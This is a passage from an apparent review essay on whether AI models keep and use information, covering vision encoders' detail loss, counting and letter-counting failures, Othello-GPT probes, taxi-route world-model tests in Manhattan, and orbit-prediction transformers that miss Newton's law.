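Fu and colleagues tested how much visible detail four encoders had kept: CLIP and SigLIP, which were both trained on captions, DINOv2, and one trained to classify images. Each was already connected to the language model Vicuna by a trained projector. The developers had kept the encoders fixed when they trained these systems, so each full model contained the same encoder that Fu and colleagues tested alone.

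One task used two photographs of the same scene in different light or from different angles. The first had one dot and the second had four, and the task was to find which of the four marked the same point as the first photograph's dot. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared the patch vector at the first dot with the vectors at the other four and chose the most similar. This required no extra training or language model. They then asked the full model the same question in words, once with the photographs and once with a blank image.

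Another task was to decide which of two objects was closer to the camera. Here the researchers had to train a small network to estimate distance from the encoder's vectors, which gave the encoder an advantage over the full model.

| Task | Encoder | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model with blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points | CLIP | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Matching points | DINOv2 | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
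| Choosing the closer object | CLIP | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Choosing the closer object | DINOv2 | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |

On point matching, the full models did no better with the photographs than without them. They also chose each answer letter about as often either way, which suggests that their answers came mainly from biases in the language model, such as a preference for option A. The same drop in performance from encoder to full model appeared in three widely used systems, InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose developers had trained the encoders along with the rest of the model.

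The researchers next looked for the stage where the information became useless. They repeated the encoder test on the image vectors inside the projector and the layers of the language model, and the test mostly still worked. Adding trainable vectors to the prompt helped only a little, so unclear wording was not the main problem. Finally, they trained the encoder, the projector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model generally helped most. It also increased the model's attention to the dots and made its choice of letters more balanced.

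These findings are compatible with those of Tong and colleagues. CLIP did much worse than DINOv2 at matching points, as one would expect if caption training preserves less fine detail. But the full models failed to use even the detail that CLIP had kept, and DINOv2's large advantage disappeared. Tong and colleagues selected images that CLIP encoded almost identically, while Fu and colleagues used tasks that encoders could often do, so neither study can establish what share of everyday errors comes from each cause.

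These models may waste visual information because they rely on things having names. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that they do best when a visual target corresponds to a clear concept in language, such as a dog rather than an unremarkable point on a wall. But the language model can sometimes do visual processing itself. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) limited how far the image vectors in three CLIP-based models could draw on their context, and found that the language model largely made up for it.

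### How researchers locate the loss

When a model miscounts the cups on a table, researchers can train a linear probe to predict the correct number from the encoder's vectors. If the probe succeeds, the error arises later in the model. If it fails, they need to try other kinds of probe before concluding that the encoder caused the error.

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) applied this method to three models that gave wrong coordinates for objects in an image. Probes read the correct positions from the encoders with 100 per cent accuracy on new examples. They were less accurate on the language model's layers, which suggests a problem in the transfer from the encoder. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the detail mostly survived the transfer but had little effect on the answer.

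In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) added an intervention to test whether the information a probe finds can affect the answer. They showed four small open models pictures of one to nine objects, and trained some probes to predict the true number and others to predict the model's answer. Most kinds of probe recovered the true number well, even though the models often answered wrongly. Probes for the true number were most accurate in earlier layers than probes for the answer, and the two relied on different directions in the model's internal numbers.

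The researchers then changed those internal numbers while the model was running, pushing them away from the pattern for its wrong answer and towards the pattern for the right one. Accuracy rose, whereas pushes of the same size in random directions lowered it. This shows that the direction the probe found can influence the answer, but not that the model could have corrected itself, because the researchers needed to know the right answer to choose the push. In a more practical method, they trained a detector to recognise from the internal numbers when the model was likely to be wrong, and asked the model again only in those cases. That raised accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points. However, the pictures were simple and the largest model had only eight billion parameters.

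Researchers can also check whether an encoder discarded a detail by replacing or retraining one part of the system at a time. If retraining only the language model improves the answers, and the system beats a version that receives blank images, the encoder must have kept some of the relevant detail, because no later part could have recreated it. Replacing the encoder is less conclusive, because an improvement could mean either that the old encoder lacked the detail or that it held the detail in a form that was harder for the language model to use.

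### Fine visual detail in 2026 models

The best models have improved greatly since GPT-4V. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading systems on 55 sets of visual tasks and compared their results with published human scores where these existed. The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the paper's categories.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Other five models | People |
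|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 93.8–97.5 | 98.0 |
| Spatial relations in a flat image | 96.0 | 79.3–89.1 | 95.8 |
| Telling apart fine details | 86.1 | 64.0–77.0 | 96.5 |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 69.6–80.3 | 94.0 |

On these tests, GPT-6 Astra now matches people at text and position, two of the nine weaknesses listed in 2024. It remains about ten points behind on fine differences and eleven behind on counting. It also estimates depth less accurately than a specialised model, with an error of 0.63 compared with 0.44. Rasheed and colleagues conclude that general-purpose systems have become better at interpreting images than at measuring or reproducing them precisely.

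Models' counting looks much worse on Su, Lin and colleagues' *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions about such things as how many eggs three trays can hold. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score of eight models, 65.6 per cent, but scored only 27.5 per cent on counting. The researchers marked a question as solved if any of three attempts was right, so scores for a single attempt would likely be lower.

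The low scores are partly due to how Su and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only questions that three people had independently answered correctly, then removed those that models already answered easily. This selection puts people's scores close to 100 per cent and lowers the models' scores. The test shows that the best models still get many easy counting questions wrong, but the 82.7 in the table is a better guide to Astra's general performance on counting tests. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) also found that models were weak at counting, with a best score of 57 per cent, though on only 21 questions.

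Many models also still repeat a familiar answer regardless of what the picture shows. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered well-known visual illusions so that a different answer became correct, and many models still gave the old one. A high score on the original illusions may therefore come from training on text about them, just as the models in the Fu study could answer without a photograph.

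None of these tests shows where the newest models go wrong. Probes and interventions need access to a model's internal numbers, which OpenAI does not release for GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can measure its miscounts but can't tell whether its encoder represented the right number. Changing the task gives indirect evidence. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) gave models simple tools for marking objects as they counted. With the tools, one mid-range model that had previously guessed counted fifty dots exactly. It must have been able to detect the dots, and had probably been failing to keep track of them. Most of the other models did no better with the tools, and some did worse.

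### Letters hidden inside tokens

Text must also be converted into tokens before a language model can process it. Most models use byte-pair encoding, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes as learning tokens from how often they occur. The method starts with single characters, finds the pair that most often appears side by side in a large body of text, and joins it into a new unit. "t" and "h" might become "th", which might later join with "e" to form "the". After many thousands of these merges, common words are single tokens and rarer words consist of several.

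A tokenizer might split "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". Using tokens for common strings of letters saves computation, because the model needs fewer steps to read or write a sentence. The model receives an identification number for each token and looks up a vector for it. The number for "berry" doesn't indicate that the token contains two r's, so the model has to learn this from text that happens to discuss or demonstrate spelling.

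Tokenisation hides a word's letters but doesn't destroy them, because anyone with the token list can convert the three numbers back into "strawberry" exactly. If an image encoder gave both versions of the dog image the same vectors, however, nobody could recover the dog's direction from them. The language model's difficulty is closer to the one Fu and colleagues found, where the information is available in principle but not in a form the model readily uses.

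Letter counting became a well-known failure because it is so easy for people. Models that could write essays confidently gave the wrong number of r's in "strawberry". *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, on counting the r's in 7,790 words and found that it failed on a significant share of them.

Tokens only partly explain why models miscount letters. *CharBench* (2025) tested a range of models and found that accuracy depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the tokeniser had divided the word. This suggests that counting is itself difficult for models, as it is with objects in pictures. Random strings offer another way to separate the two causes, because tokenisers split them into shorter tokens. *SyntaxBench* (2026) measured an average of 1.9 characters per token in random strings, compared with 3.2 in English text.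 If large tokens were the whole problem, models should count letters more accurately in random strings than in ordinary words.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that, by November 2025, the most advanced models answered the original strawberry question correctly but still made mistakes on misspelled and invented words. Gemini, for example, answered wrongly when the question included an extra "r" in "strawberry" and a distracting parenthesis. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. If so, a correct answer to it is weak evidence of spelling ability in general. The examples are screenshots from a few deliberate attempts to find errors, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, and they predate the leading models of late 2026.

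A model can avoid the token problem by first writing the word with a space between each letter, which usually makes every letter a separate token. It still has to copy the letters correctly and count them.

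## A model that gives taxi routes without a coherent street map

The full list of moves in a board game determines the position, so a model that reads the list has all the information it needs to work out where every piece stands. The model may still not learn to do this, because it can often guess a legal next move without knowing the whole position. Games and street maps are useful for studying this problem because researchers know the true state at each step and can check a model against it.

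### Reading a board from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change squares all over the board, but its written record is only the name of a square, such as E3.

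Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on such records. Their model, Othello-GPT, had a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for every square except the four that hold discs at the start. The researchers trained it only to predict the next move, without giving it the rules or telling it which squares were neighbours. One version learned from about 140,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves.

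The version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time on new games, and the championship version did so 5.17 per cent of the time. The rate for an untrained network was 93.29 per cent. To check whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the random training set. The retrained model still chose an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time.

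They then looked for the board inside the model by training probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, while a probe with a small neural network got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer. The same kind of neural network probe got about 25 per cent wrong on an untrained network, so training must have added something beyond whatever the probe could compute by itself from traces of the moves.

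*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The model represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a probe for "black" has to detect a pattern that keeps reversing. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, the probes classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers chose the wrong categories.

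Even an accurate probe does not show that the model uses the board to choose moves. Li and colleagues therefore changed the model's internal numbers partway through its calculation so that the probe's output for one square changed, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, for which the model could not have memorised replies. On those boards, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the model's internal numbers.

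The finding holds for more than one model design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, on Othello and recovered the board layout from all of them with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

But Othello-GPT does not always seem to rely on the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so the model may be able to use a shortcut. Editing the model's internal board still changed its moves in these endgames, which suggests that it uses both the shortcut and the board.

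### States that differ only much later

A model can make few illegal moves without tracking the state of the game at all, so Othello-GPT's low rate of illegal moves is weaker support for the probe results than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game called cumulative Connect-4. Players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and four in a row does not end the game. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal if the column has room.

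Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs, and a model picks a column at random without looking at any earlier move. A column can contain any number of discs from 0 to 1,000, and only one of those 1,001 possibilities makes it full. The share of positions in which every column has room is therefore

(1,000 / 1,001)⁷ ≈ 0.993.

In more than 99 per cent of positions, whatever the model picks is legal, even though it knows nothing about the board.

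Testing longer sequences of moves reveals what the model has not learned. Imagine one board with a single disc in column 1 and another with a single disc in column 2. Any sequence of up to 999 moves is legal on both boards or on neither. The shortest sequences that are legal on only one board have 1,000 moves. For example, a player can drop 1,000 discs into column 1 on the second board, but only 999 on the first, where the column already holds a disc.

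The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s, generalizes this idea. It applies to deterministic finite automata, which are systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Othello and a taxi moving through a street network are both examples. If the description of the system has no redundant states, then for any two different states, some sequence of moves is possible from one but not the other. That sequence may be one move long or a thousand.

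Vafa and colleagues used the theorem to design two tests. They count a model as accepting a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a threshold, usually 1 per cent. M(s) is the set of continuations the model accepts after a sequence s.

The *compression* test uses two sequences, s₁ and s₂, that lead to the same state. Since the same things can happen next, the model should accept the same continuations after both:

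M(s₁) = M(s₂).

The *distinction* test uses sequences that lead to different states. Let B be the set of continuations that are legal from the first state but become illegal from the second at their last step. The test measures how many of these the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂:

recall = |B ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |B|.

The test also measures precision. It takes the continuations that the model allows after the first sequence but not after the second, and calculates the share that are actually legal from the first state but not from the second.

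The random Connect-4 player shows why both tests are needed. It accepts every continuation after every sequence, so it gets a perfect compression score, but its recall on the distinction test is zero because it never treats two boards differently.

### Three models of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to models that give directions in Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and they took the start and end points of taxi rides from New York's 2014 records. The records did not include the routes, so the researchers generated them. One training set contained the shortest route for each ride. A second contained "noisy" shortest routes, calculated after adding random delays to the streets, like those caused by traffic. The third did not use the taxi rides and consisted of random walks, in which each turn was chosen at random from the available streets.

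Each training example listed the start, the destination, a series of compass directions such as "north" or "southeast", and an end marker. The researchers trained transformers from scratch to predict the next item, so the models had to infer the streets from these sequences alone.

When the models gave directions between pairs of points that had not appeared together in training, 96 to 99 per cent of their routes were valid, and 97 per cent of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. The models also did well on the two tests used for Othello-GPT, which check whether the next move is legal and whether a probe can find the current state. The newer tests gave very different results.

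| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds location | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Noisy shortest | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The legal-turn figures are rounded, and no model was perfect. For the random-walk model, a probe could find the taxi's location 99 per cent of the time, yet the model passed the compression test only half the time. Both results are possible because a probe picks out the location and ignores everything else in the model's internal numbers, which may include traces of the route the taxi took. If those traces affect the model's output, two taxis at the same corner with the same destination can get different directions.

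Checking only the next turn can also miss the inconsistency. The random-walk model scored 100 per cent on compression when Vafa and colleagues looked one turn ahead, but 50 per cent when they considered complete continuations.

The compression test is strict. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after the first route and failed the model on that pair if it gave any turn in them a probability of 1 per cent or less after the second. If a continuation averaged 25 turns, that would be 750 turns for each pair. A model that was inconsistent on one turn in 1,000, independently each time, would then fail about half of the pairs, so a score of 50 per cent does not mean that the model is inconsistent across half of Manhattan.

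The scores also depend on the threshold. When the researchers lowered it to one in a million, the random-walk model's compression score rose to 99 per cent, but its distinction recall fell to 11 per cent because it accepted many turns that should have separated different states. At one in 10,000, it did well on all three measures, scoring 79 per cent on compression, 100 per cent on distinction precision and 97 per cent on distinction recall. The models trained on efficient routes scored below 50 per cent on both distinction measures at every threshold tested.

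### What happens after a detour

To test whether the inconsistencies affect a practical task, Vafa and colleagues added detours. As a model gave directions one turn at a time, they sometimes replaced its choice with a random legal turn, and the model had to continue from there. They made sure the taxi could still reach its destination. The table shows the share of valid routes for each probability of a detour per turn.

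| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The drop from 99 to 69 per cent is worse than it may look. Shortest routes held out for testing averaged about 39 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of trips would include one:

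1 − 0.99³⁹ ≈ 0.32.

The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, give or take about five, so the shortest-path model probably failed on most trips with a detour. A driver with a map would usually find another route.

Quanta Magazine attributes this fragility to a "corner-by-corner patchwork of conflicting best guesses" in place of a consistent map. That description fits the shortest-path model well, but the random-walk model much less so. The random-walk model failed half of the compression tests, yet it still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when the researchers interfered with half of its turns. A model can therefore be inconsistent by a strict standard and still work in most situations.

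### Why random routes teach more

A shortest route never includes a wrong turn, so a model trained on such routes has no examples of how to recover from one. The pneumonia records had a similar gap for asthmatic patients who did not receive intensive care. Random walks include loops and turns away from the destination, so together they cover the possible moves at almost every intersection.

The two versions of Othello-GPT allow a second comparison. Vafa and colleagues ran their tests on the models that Li and colleagues had trained.

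| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0% | 65% | 27% | 5% |
| Random | 98% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Without interference, both models completed valid games every time. Vafa explains in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* that two computers playing at random would show a model the full set of possible moves, "even the bad moves championship players wouldn't make".

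Variety in the training data is the most plausible explanation, but these experiments do not separate its effect from those of dataset size and model size. The random-walk model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 4.7 billion tokens, while the shortest-path model had 89 million parameters and was trained on 120 million tokens. For Othello, there were more than 100 times as many random games as championship games.

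The model trained on noisy shortest routes helps separate these explanations. It had the same 1.5 billion parameters as the random-walk model and 1.7 billion tokens of training data, about 14 times as much as the shortest-path model. But it did no better than the shortest-path model on compression and did worse after detours. More data and a larger network helped little while the training routes remained efficient. To settle the question, researchers would need to train identical models on equal amounts of each kind of route.

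The shortest-path model's low score on the distinction test partly reflects the difference between a legal route and an efficient one. The researchers trained it only on shortest routes, and a perfect predictor of those would give almost no probability to a legal turn that led away from the destination. The test would count this as rejecting the turn. This problem affects the compression test less, because the shortest way on from a corner does not depend on how the taxi got there. However, the researchers generated the routes for that test by random walks, and a model trained on shortest routes would have seen few like them. The model's low scores are evidence that it did not learn the street map, but not that it learned its training data badly.

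### The map drawn from the model's directions

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that the models' directions implied. They placed the intersections in their true positions and collected 6,400 routes from a model. Their program followed each route and added the real streets along it. When a direction matched no real street, the program invented one, choosing the street that let it follow the route furthest. It could not add streets longer than half a mile or attach more than four to an intersection.

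Even for the random-walk model, the result looked little like Manhattan. Some streets labelled "northwest" ran east, and other streets would have needed flyovers to cross the ones below. The program could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes.

A few isolated errors might also have produced an incoherent map, so the researchers randomly corrupted correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, which suggests that the model's errors were not isolated.

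But the drawing shows which streets would have to exist for the model's directions to work, and these may differ from the streets the model represents internally. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines the internals of the same random-walk model and reports a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan. The paper separates three things a model needs to do: represent the streets, keep track of where it is, and use both to choose a turn.

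Occasional tracking errors could reconcile the two findings. If the model had an accurate map but sometimes placed the taxi one block away from its real position, it could give a direction that was possible from the wrong position but impossible from the real one. The drawing program would then add a nonexistent street to fit that direction. Such errors would have to be infrequent, because the location probe was right 99 per cent of the time for this model.

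The 2026 analysis makes it hard to maintain that the random-walk model lacks a street map. It does not rescue the models trained on efficient routes, which are the ones that broke down after detours. It also shows a limit of testing a model only by its outputs, which can reveal inconsistent behaviour but not its cause. (Another output test, the inductive bias probe, examines how a model generalises from a small amount of new data.)

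### A general failure or narrow training

In 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that large language models do not form proper world models of anything. He defines a world model as a stable, lasting representation of a set of entities, which a system can update as things change, like the record of the board that a conventional chess program keeps. He accepts that language models know a great deal but says they reconstruct it from fragments of text each time, so they may call an American actor British one day and American the next.

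Marcus's main example is chess. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that illegal move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, to play illegal moves after four moves in one game and six in another. Marcus points out that the training data for these models probably includes the rules and millions of games. They play the opening well because the same moves occur in many recorded games, but by the middle of a game they reach positions that nobody has recorded.

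Marcus treats Othello-GPT as the one solid result for the opposing view. He knew of no one who had extracted a world model from a system trained on anything more complicated than Othello. The map of Manhattan reported in 2026 is now a second candidate, although its model was trained only on Manhattan, just as Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello.

These results count against the view that predicting the next token can never produce a world model, but they don't show that a general-purpose language model has one for chess. Most of the chess games available to it come from people who were trying to win, so its training resembles that of the championship Othello model. We should expect it to make illegal moves in unfamiliar positions both if narrow data is the cause and if Marcus is right, so those moves can't settle the disagreement. Training a model on random chess games would be a better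 test, and a computer can generate as many of them as researchers want.

Even if narrow data causes the problem, it may be hard to fix outside games. A computer can generate random Othello games because programmers know all the rules. Nobody can do the same for a hospital or a legal dispute, and writing about them mostly covers what people actually did.

Other writers question whether a system must have either a proper world model or none. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a single model can contain both real internal structure and shallow shortcuts, and that researchers should ask which of them handles a given task. Othello-GPT's endgames fit this description. *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, an earlier reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly describes people's world models as messy thought patterns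 that approximate the ideal when they work well. This weakens the argument that odd mistakes alone show a system has no world model, but it is less of an answer to the detour results, where a small change made a model fail on most of the trips it affected.

Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models, the newest from early 2024. They used puzzles about three people in three seats, with clues such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. The researchers then gave it two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether various further clues could be true. It passed this version of the compression test 21 per cent of the time. The eight models tested scored between 8 and 53 per cent. These results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which are several generations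 newer.

The more recent evidence is weaker. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, a blog post by jonathan (2026), reports that leading models still lose track of the chessboard and sometimes make illegal moves on a test called ChessBench. The post relies on a summary written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Also, an illegal move alone can't show whether a model tracked the board incorrectly or tracked it correctly but failed to use that information.

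The compression and distinction tests are also hard to apply to ordinary language because they need a complete set of states and rules to check the model against. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) adapts the approach to tasks with no single correct answer by testing whether a model's responses are consistent. This can reveal contradictions without a list of states. But a consistent model can still miss the distinctions that matter, as the random Connect-4 player does despite its perfect compression score.

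## A model that predicts planetary orbits without the law of gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His rules predicted where a planet would be but did not explain why, and they applied only to orbits. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from general laws of motion and gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network trained to predict orbits also learns the general laws behind them.

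The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the position of every body at intervals of a week or six months. They left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict each position from the earlier ones. To turn positions into tokens, the researchers divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins about 0.014 AU wide and gave each bin its own token.

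The model predicted orbits in new solar systems very well. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at a distance r is

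F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. If the model represented this state, it should need only a few examples to learn to output the force.

### The inductive bias probe

A model that has seen only a few examples of a new task has to guess the rest. Its *inductive bias* is the kind of guess it tends to make. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that if a model had learned Newtonian mechanics, it would base its guesses on the Newtonian state. Their *inductive bias probe* tests this by adapting a model to many small, artificial tasks.

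The simplest version uses a marker that starts at the first of five places in a row and can move left, move right or stay. The sequences "right, stay" and "right, right, left" both leave it in the second place. After training a model to predict legal moves, the researchers give each place a random label, 0 or 1. They then fine-tune the model, or train it further, on 100 sequences, each given the label of the place where it ends. If "right, stay" has the label 1, a model that tracks the marker should also give a 1 to "right, right, left". A model could also do this by luck, so the researchers repeat the procedure with 100 sets of random labels, starting each time from the model trained only on legal moves.

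Let m(x) be the adapted model's answer for a sequence x, and φ(x) the state that x leads to. The probe produces two scores, based on

P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)) and P(m(x) ≠ m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

The first score measures whether the model treats equal states alike, and the second measures whether it treats different states differently. The researchers rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The scores correspond to the compression and distinction tests on the Manhattan models, but those tests evaluated a model as it was, whereas this probe evaluates how a model learns.

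On the five-place task, the transformer's top-ranked move was always legal, but it scored 0.48 for treating equal states alike and 0.68 for distinguishing different ones. An LSTM, an older network that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same two measures. On Othello, a transformer trained on 20 million games chose legal moves 99.9 per cent of the time and scored 0.70 and 0.62.

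The Othello models tended to merge different boards that had the same legal moves. The transformer's score for separating boards was 0.46 when their legal moves matched and 0.63 when they did not. This is understandable, because the models were trained only to predict the next move. When the researchers fine-tuned one model to reconstruct the whole board, many of its incorrect boards still had exactly the right legal moves.

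The probe's results should be treated with caution. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84 on Othello, at least as good as the trained one's scores. But when the researchers taught both to tell whether black or white had more discs, the trained transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 per cent. The paper reports correlations of 0.48 to 0.96 between a combined probe score and accuracy on three such tasks, and concludes that models with better probe scores learn them better. It doesn't give the signs of the correlations. Recalculating them from the paper's tables gives the same sizes but negative signs, so better probe scores went with worse accuracy. A single untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of the negative correlation. The comparison therefore doesn't support the probe, but it doesn't show that the probe is wrong.

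The researchers labeled orbits with simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities. They compared the transformer with an "oracle", a small model given the true state as input. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to output force. They began with the eight planets of our solar system, gave it the correct force at 1 per cent of the points, and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, while an oracle that averaged the forces of the two most similar known states did well with the same examples.

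In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 varied systems. To find what law its predictions implied, they ran *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of 1,000 predictions each.

| Sample | The implied force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
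| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these formulas resembles Newton's law, whereas the same search on the oracle's predictions found m₁m₂ / r² in all five samples. The second formula does not include distance. If m₁ is in solar masses, as in the simulations, the formula is practically constant, because no planet exceeded a thousandth of a solar mass.

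Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, they drew all five samples at random from the same test set and used the same fine-tuned model each time, so the model computed a single function throughout. More likely, its predictions follow no short formula, and the search settled on a different poor fit for each sample.

Missing information could explain part of the failure. The force on a planet depends on its mass, m₁, but its path hardly does, since a light planet and a heavy one can follow the same orbit around the same star. The star barely moves in response to the planet, so the recorded positions contain almost no information about m₁. Unlike the model, the oracle received the masses.

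The researchers ran several checks that limit this objection. In the larger test, they added two correct forces from every test system to the training data, from which the model could in principle have learned the effect of that system's masses. In the solar system test, they rescaled the forces along each orbit so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of mass, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move and their positions carry information about mass. The formula they recovered was m₁ / exp(r), which is simpler but still wrong.

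They ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each prompt, they gave 450 positions of a planet, with the Sun at the origin, and the strength of the force at ten of them. They labeled the force values "outcomes", without mentioning force, and asked the model for the missing ones.

In the published example, the outcome is about 0.00002908 at (−26.06, −7.01) and 0.00002909 at (−26.04, −7.08). Multiplying either by the squared distance from the Sun gives about 0.0212. A model that noticed this could calculate the outcome at the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), as

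0.0212 / (20.28² + 15.66²) ≈ 0.0000323.

Most of the language models' predictions were poor. Newton's law had presumably appeared many times in their training data, so the difficulty was probably in recognising that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models are now well over a year old, so it is weak evidence about current models.

### Neighbouring positions as unrelated tokens

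*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit transformer failed because of how its designers set it up, starting with the tokens. Before training, each of the 7,000 bins has a vector of 768 random numbers, so the vector for 1 AU is no more like the vector for the next bin than like the vector for 40 AU. Narrow bins record a position precisely, but the model has to learn from the orbits which positions are near each other.

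Liu and colleagues tested how well the published model had learned a map of space by training a linear probe to read each bin's coordinate from its vector. The R-squared, which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a useless one, was about 0.86. Because the bins are evenly spaced over 100 AU, this corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. When they used the probe to draw a circular orbit, the points formed four fuzzy clusters. They argue that a model without an accurate map can't reliably calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

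The model may still contain an accurate map in a form that a linear probe can't read, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It must have some usable information about which bins are close together, or it could not predict the next position so accurately.

To find out what helps a model learn the map, the researchers trained small transformers on simple waves. For V bins and D training tokens, the shortfall from a perfect map was roughly

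1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins made the shortfall about 2.5 times larger, and doubling the data made it about 2.2 times smaller. In larger runs with 7,000 bins, adding data eventually brought little improvement, while cutting the number of bins to 128 helped a great deal. But in the orbit data, 128 bins would each be 0.78 AU wide, which is too coarse to follow the Earth around the Sun.

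Liu and colleagues therefore gave the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, in which 1.00 and 1.01 are close from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that errors build up in a rollout, and with ordinary numbers nothing pulls the output back to a fixed list of values. In their tests, the planet often fell into the star or flew away.

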